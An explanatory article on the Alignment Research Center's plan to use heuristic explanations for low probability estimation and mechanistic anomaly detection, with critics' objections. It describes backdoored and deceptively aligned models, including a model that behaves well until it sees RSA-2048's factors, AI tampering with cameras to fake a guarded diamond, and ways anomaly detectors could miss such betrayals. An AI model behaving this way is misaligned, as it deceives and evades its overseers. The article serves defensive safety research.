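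ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function. It considers informal obfuscation much more plausible, since most trained networks are still largely opaque to researchers. The impossibility result shows that no efficient method can work for every circuit, but it is unknown how close trained networks come to this worst case.

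### Building the explanation during training

In the circuit example, a defender who has the attacker's original key can easily win by calculating the true answer for the given input and comparing it with the circuit's output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get the same advantage for neural networks by building the explanation during training. ARC says cryptographic arguments suggest that extracting everything a network has learned from its finished weights is infeasible, but that extracting it from the training process is probably possible.

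This strategy works against obfuscation only if training itself does the obfuscating. Suppose the training data includes an obfuscated program that someone else wrote, and the network learns to run it. Someone watching the training would see the network acquire the program but would never see the unobfuscated original. ARC's formal "train and explain" principle doesn't solve this, because it allows a different explaining program for each training method. The program for this method could have the secret built in, and the principle would then be true even if no one could write that program.

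Finding the explanation could also take a lot of computation. If it takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an *alignment tax* of 100%. ARC considers this a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. But the formal principle would still hold if finding the explanation took ten times as long as training. Christiano told a reader that ARC is prepared to give up on any method whose computation grows faster than that of training.

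ARC still has no non-trivial example of the strategy that it fully understands. The AlgZoo models would be a natural test, because they take little compute to train and do simple tasks with known answers. Christiano said that explaining them would be a huge milestone. ARC explained the networks with 10 and 32 weights by hand, which doesn't test the strategy. The second bet would pass the test if an algorithm built the advice while one of the larger networks trained, using about as much compute as the training.

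A reader who commented on *Returning to ARC* reported using a private tool to calculate the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights. The reported result, 0.953019, matches the sampled figure in every digit. Sampling would need roughly 180 billion runs to be precise to six decimal places, so the match may mean that both figures come from the same sample. ARC's challenge is instead to produce an estimate that does as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

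Chess programs would be a harder test. Christiano expects an explanation of such a program to predict how often it wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. He thinks finding an explanation would be about as hard as finding one for a language model, although in chess the source of the inputs is known.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. ARC supported him in writing up his objections and drew attention to them on its blog. By his account, ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of working, while he puts the chance at about zero.

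His first doubt is whether anyone can create a formal language for heuristic arguments. Doing so would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and he thinks ARC has not got very far. Hilton replied that ARC's work would probably be useful even if it produced only a framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. The full explanation for that pairing lies in American political history, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact, which he calls an *empirical regularity*. But if an explanation may include brute facts, it could also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and then it would explain nothing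 that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which brute facts to allow.

Hilton first suggested setting the question aside until ARC had a working notion of explanation, but later agreed that no realistic application could avoid it. Christiano gave a more definite answer in 2026. He wrote that in 2025 ARC still expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, including how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning. Only facts about data from an unknown source may remain unexplained, and an explanation should use the simplest ones that suffice. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

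This answer gives a principled line, but it depends on a method for separating what a network has learned about the world from the calculations it performs. Christiano says this still needs real work and that ARC is not focusing on it yet.

Another objection is that a search for explanations could pursue the wrong ones. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search that rewards such connections might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts that matter. Limiting the search to what the network "knows" doesn't obviously help. Matolcsi doubts that this phrase has a clear meaning, and it makes no sense for a tiny network that picks out the second-largest number.

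A reader answered that training solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from a theory, but it learns this as training reduces its loss. Matolcsi replied that training has an easier task, because it only has to find what improves performance. An explanation also has to cover things that hardly affect performance, such as a network's hidden intentions, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect it either.

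Christiano now thinks that ARC doesn't need to divide effort in this way. The new plan relies on a single explanation that covers all the structure training put into the weights and leaves unstructured details to the estimator. A very specific question may need some extra advice, roughly as long as the question. He acknowledges that this makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The plan also requires explanations as complete as the ones ARC has so far found only for its smallest networks.

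Matolcsi also points out that a network's success may depend on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the web, an explanation of its success has to include why those tools work. ARC's answer while he was there was that the explanation only needs to contain as much information as the model has. He never understood how this could explain the model's actual success instead of the model's beliefs about it. Christiano replied that the explanation should include facts about the environment, such as "the calculator gives correct results", and that a program can learn these by predicting data, as networks do.

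A related problem is that we often explain events by someone's goals. We expect a shop to have food because its employees are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even if we don't know where the food comes from. Matolcsi thinks explanations of AI systems will need such steps too. But "the system wants this result and is good at getting it" doesn't distinguish an honest method from a dishonest one. Christiano agreed for the case where an AI system delegates its task to a new system it has built. The first system would be uncertain how the new one will behave, and ARC's plan doesn't promise that every later system will be safe.

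Explaining a model during training is also difficult, because language models spend much of their training learning to predict the next word, long before they learn the tasks people care about. The explanation would have to start during that stage and be general enough to adapt to any later behaviour, which Matolcsi finds daunting. He also notes that a company might keep building on a base model it trained years earlier. ARC could not have watched that training, and might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

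Finally, Matolcsi worries that ARC's work on small networks avoids the hardest question, because a network that finds the second-largest of ten random numbers has no unexplainable facts about the world to learn. He said he would be extremely impressed by a method that explained several networks trained on different tasks, and would then have some hope for realistic networks. Explaining networks trained on a single task would change his mind much less.

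Christiano defends this order of work. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail on networks in well-defined settings with no unknown data, such as a Python interpreter. *Returning to ARC* gives a significant probability that ARC would recognise such a failure within 6 to 12 months.

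## What would this do for the safety of AI systems?

ARC has two uses in mind for its explanations. *Low probability estimation* would estimate how often a model fails when the failures are too rare to appear in tests. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag cases where a model gets a good-looking result in an unusual way. In both, a program would use the explanation without a person having to understand it.

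### Training against an estimated rate of catastrophe

A failure that never occurs in training can still occur later. A company may run a model on far more inputs after release than during training, and some users will search for inputs that make it misbehave. A model might also look for signs that it is in training and behave well only then, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center described a simple training scheme against such failures. Developers first build a *catastrophe detector*, a program C that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C could be a group of language models that investigates each output at length. Training then searches for a distribution of inputs on which the model M causes as many catastrophes as possible, while adjusting M to cause as few as possible. Both steps need the rate of catastrophe, which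 is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from the current distribution.

Suppose this rate is one in a million and each training step runs the model on 10,000 inputs. About 99% of the steps then contain no catastrophe for training to correct. A mechanistic estimate of the rate could be above zero at every step, and gradient descent could lower it by adjusting the weights. Wilson Wu and colleagues argue that a model trained this way could learn to avoid a dangerous event it had never encountered. On their wide random networks, cumulant propagation beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than sampling could detect with the same computation.

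### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested low probability estimation on three trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and these models score each of 48,262 tokens on how likely it is to come next. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score on random inputs.

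The inputs came from eight simple recipes, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each model and recipe, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. In that many random samples, even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

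Two of their four methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target token exactly when the input contains a word that appears in one of every million inputs. We could draw inputs that contain the word half the time and count each success as 2/1,000,000 instead of 1. The average would still be one in a million, but a few dozen runs would be enough to estimate it.

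The other two use *activation extrapolation*. They record the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fit a statistical description to them, and calculate how often values that follow this description would produce the target token.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent token gradient | Importance sampling that makes helpful tokens more common at each position separately | Best on the smaller models |
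| Metropolis–Hastings | Importance sampling that changes one token at a time, so it can find combinations | Best on the larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits each set of internal values into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them | Third |
| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than always giving the same answer |

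The third method applies the presumption of independence. It can pair every first part with every second part across the recorded inputs, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. This is enough to detect events as rare as one in a billion, provided the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling therefore performed better, but Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Developers already train models on such inputs, which is called *adversarial training*, but this can't help if nobody can find any. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a certain value. Finding such an input is infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of getting one by treating the hash as random.

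### Which method is best depends on the cost of a mistake

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they had fitted to the true probabilities.

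Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. Their own score stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When they compared the raw estimates, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

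They also adapted a method from physics that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many simulated sets of internal values. Each round keeps the sets closest to producing the target token and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. If half survive each round, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds. The estimated probability is the product of the surviving fractions.

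When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because it usually overestimates. That bias may be useful in a safety test, though it would also cause false alarms.

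The new method also has weaknesses. It relies on a fitted description that treats the internal values as independent, and some of the values it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The measured probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has an error of about 48%.

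Both studies used small models, inputs made of unrelated tokens, and events that consist of a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues have since used importance sampling on complete answers to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply when asked the same question repeatedly.

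Other researchers extrapolate from the behaviour they can observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that measures how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then uses the questions most likely to do so to forecast behaviour over a much larger number of questions. The method relies on future questions resembling the test questions, and it would miss a model that behaves differently outside testing. ARC moved to simpler networks after the 2024 experiments, as Hilton explained in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

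### Can anyone estimate the rates that matter?

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts its plan, discusses this use in *Low Probability Estimation*. His biggest worry is that it may not work at all. For example, someone might give a chatbot ten random English words and want to know the probability that it writes at least 100 words in reply and ends with "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

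Correlations between properties of the input cause another problem. Suppose an explanation shows that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from how people write prompts, so the model's weights may contain no trace of it.

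ARC answers that the estimator only needs as much information about such connections as the model has. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a model that is planning something, since the plan would depend on the model's estimate of how likely its opportunity is. But he expects that a model usually has no information about how often it will misbehave by accident, so this standard would not help with ordinary failures.

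Training a model to lower the estimates might still be useful, even if nobody trusts the exact numbers. Matolcsi likes this idea and thinks researchers could try it with much simpler tools than ARC's. But someone would have to construct realistic distributions on which the model might misbehave, without being able to identify a single bad input. The estimator would also have to be very reliable, because training would exploit its mistakes.

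One of Christiano's own examples shows how a model could keep a dangerous behaviour through training. The model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that current methods cannot factorise. Humanity will eventually have enough computing power to find the factors, and the model can check them by multiplication. But a random guess at one of the factors would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would therefore be so small that training would do practically nothing to remove the behaviour. ARC acknowledges the problem and believes that it needs a more sophisticated method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

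### Good results for the wrong reason

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the aim of anomaly detection as detecting bad behaviour without having to know in advance exactly what it looks like.

The standard example comes from Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and an AI model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. We want to distinguish cases where it predicts the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts someone will tamper with the cameras. The pictures are the same in both, so we can't tell which case we are in from the model's predictions of them.

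In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi describes the intended solution for a model that guards the diamond. Developers first collect many cases in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras, and find an explanation of why the model's actions lead to pictures of a diamond. In all these cases, the explanation is that the cameras show a diamond because it is really there. Later, a program compares the model's internal activity with this explanation. If the model steals the diamond and fakes the pictures, the pictures still look right, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for them, so the program raises an alarm.

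An anomaly detector shouldn't flag an input just because it is unusual. *MAD Agenda* distinguishes anomaly detection from spotting inputs unlike those seen in training. If a burglar brings an unfamiliar drill, for example, the diamond may still be safe for the normal reason.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a version of this without heuristic arguments. They trained detectors on the internal activity of language models deliberately taught to answer wrongly in certain contexts. The detectors had to flag cases that differed substantially from the training cases. Some detectors did this well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such detectors might be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to test them.

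The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own version doesn't exist yet, so nobody has tested it. In ARC's 2026 account of its plans, Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or given serious evidence for it. He says he can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it works on explaining why models get a low loss.

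Some related problems have precise definitions. *MAD Agenda* proposes conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress, and ARC's 2024 game between an attacker and a defender concerns deliberately altered functions. But defining an anomaly in an ordinary trained network would require deciding which differences between two explanations matter.

### False alarms and missed betrayals

ARC often avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming that a slow, trusted model exists. A faster model learns to give the same answers, and the detector has to flag when they would differ, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that this makes the task much easier. The slow model could be a chess program that examines every possible continuation, and the fast one a neural network that chooses good moves quickly. They often agree, but he can't imagine matching parts of one to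 parts of the other well enough to tell when the network is losing on purpose.

Without a trusted model, the detector can only compare new cases with the original ones. Matolcsi imagines a burglar who sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault, and a model that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in place, but nothing like this happened in the original cases. It is hard to see how a program would classify the defence as normal and the faked pictures as abnormal. ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur, though others there expected them to be rarer than Matolcsi did.

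ARC's proposed answer relies on tampering being fragile. If a model has tampered with two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the model was honestly guarding the diamond, removing half of its actions might let the burglar succeed, but the cameras would still agree. So the detector could look for actions whose partial removal makes the cameras disagree.

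Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but points out a case where it fails. If a burglar tries to tamper with the cameras and the model defends them all, removing half the defence also makes the pictures disagree, so an honest model would set off the alarm. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The test could also miss a model that hires someone else to do the tampering, because removing part of the hiring doesn't leave half the cameras tampered with.

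A model that has been pretending to behave well is an even harder case. Defining "the usual reason" narrowly will cause many false alarms, but a broad definition might cover a betrayal, since the model behaved well in training and is now betraying its developers for the same reason, to gain power.

Hilton conceded much of this in his reply to Matolcsi's posts. He was most concerned about false alarms, estimates too small for training to use, and brute facts that an explanation has to take as given. He reported that Christiano still thought ARC could deal with all three. Hilton based his own case for the research less on these two uses than on the value of a general framework for heuristic arguments.

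### Inputs from an unknown source

The matching sampling principle assumes that someone can write down the distribution of inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions people will ask a chatbot. Winer assumes a general form for that distribution and uses examples to fill in the details.

For example, suppose each input is a number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and the model fails when the number is above 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. With T examples, we could estimate this rate by counting failures, or by estimating the mean and then calculating the rate from the normal curve. The squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but the second method's is about 70 times smaller.

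That advantage depends on the inputs following a normal distribution. If extreme values are more common than the curve predicts, the calculation will underestimate the failure rate no matter how many examples we have. For real inputs, we might instead assume they come from a generative network with unknown weights, trained to produce realistic examples. ARC has spent very little time on this, but Winer says the problem has recently gone from one ARC didn't know how to approach to a list of limited technical questions.

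### What should count as harm?

In the scheme for training against catastrophes, a catastrophe is whatever the detector C flags as one. Wu and Hilton show how to make an informal failure precise, for example by replacing "the model writes buggy code" with "GPT-4, when asked whether this code contains any bugs, ends its answer with YES". A program can evaluate the second definition, but that definition is wrong whenever GPT-4 misjudges the code. ARC acknowledges that a model M smarter than C could learn to produce catastrophes that C fails to flag, and training M against C would reward this.

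Winer goes further and asks for a precise function that measures how good any output is. He doubts that any short set of rules could capture morality, and would prefer an AI that serves its user's current preferences and leaves hard questions for the user to judge later. But such an AI could satisfy its user by changing what the user thinks. Telling a real improvement in the world from one the user only believes in is a technical problem, and the vault example is a small version of it. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's plan and expects that ARC won't be able to test any solution for years.

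A reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that explaining a network can't establish whether it is safe, because an explanation could account for everything the network knows and still not identify the dangerous parts. On this view, the weights don't determine which of the network's many computations are relevant to human purposes. The reader compared the network to an employee. Whether the employee did what the manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager misunderstood and who else was affected, none of which is in the employee's head.

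Christiano's replies to other readers suggest how ARC would get around this. A mechanistic explanation of a chess program would never include the fact that the program isn't trying to win. But an estimate of its chance of winning a particular game would be lower when it wasn't trying, because trying is part of what makes it win. Similarly, we could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if we investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when a model tries to seize control.

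This replaces a definition of harm with a prediction of what people would conclude. It fails if a model seizes control in a way that no investigation would notice. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants but wouldn't be completely safe. For the remaining cases, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, for example by defining the diamond as whatever normally causes the cameras to show one. Christiano has ideas about why this should work but says they are far from complete.

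### Christiano's estimate of the stakes

Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for controlling AI will stop working before AI is broadly better than people. Most of these methods reward good behaviour during training, watch for bad behaviour, or adjust training in the hope that good behaviour carries over to new situations. They could all fail together if capable models generally learn to do whatever training rewards. ARC's approach might still work then, because it would penalise a model for what the model would do in situations that training can't reproduce.

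He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He expects that success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking control. Overall, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

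Christiano considers even this small reduction exceptional for one project. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its claims are now specific enough to refute. These are his personal judgements, and they depend on both of his bets about explanations.

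### The case for explanations that people can read

Researchers looking for parts of a network that people can understand have already had results on large language models. According to Parulekar and Liu, they have found simple structure in the internal activity behind a model's refusals, recovered features that people can recognise, and changed models' behaviour by adjusting their internal activity in particular directions. ARC's methods, by contrast, have so far beaten sampling only on random networks and a few tiny trained ones.

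A readable explanation can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Christiano says that a heuristic explanation of a chess program would let people extract the rules of chess only if they had a precise question whose answer was the rules. Someone who can read the program's mechanism might recognise the rules, or an unexpected goal, without asking about them. Even a partial reading can reveal such things, while ARC's estimates need a nearly complete explanation.

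But a partial understanding of a model may miss the dangerous part, and a researcher who finds it may have no good way to remove it. Some interpretability researchers therefore aim for an understanding strong enough that developers could train against it. Christiano thinks this goal is very similar to ARC's and that ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed, though he admits he is biased. He doubts that any existing mechanistic interpretability method can fully explain the models in AlgZoo, and ARC's methods can't yet either.
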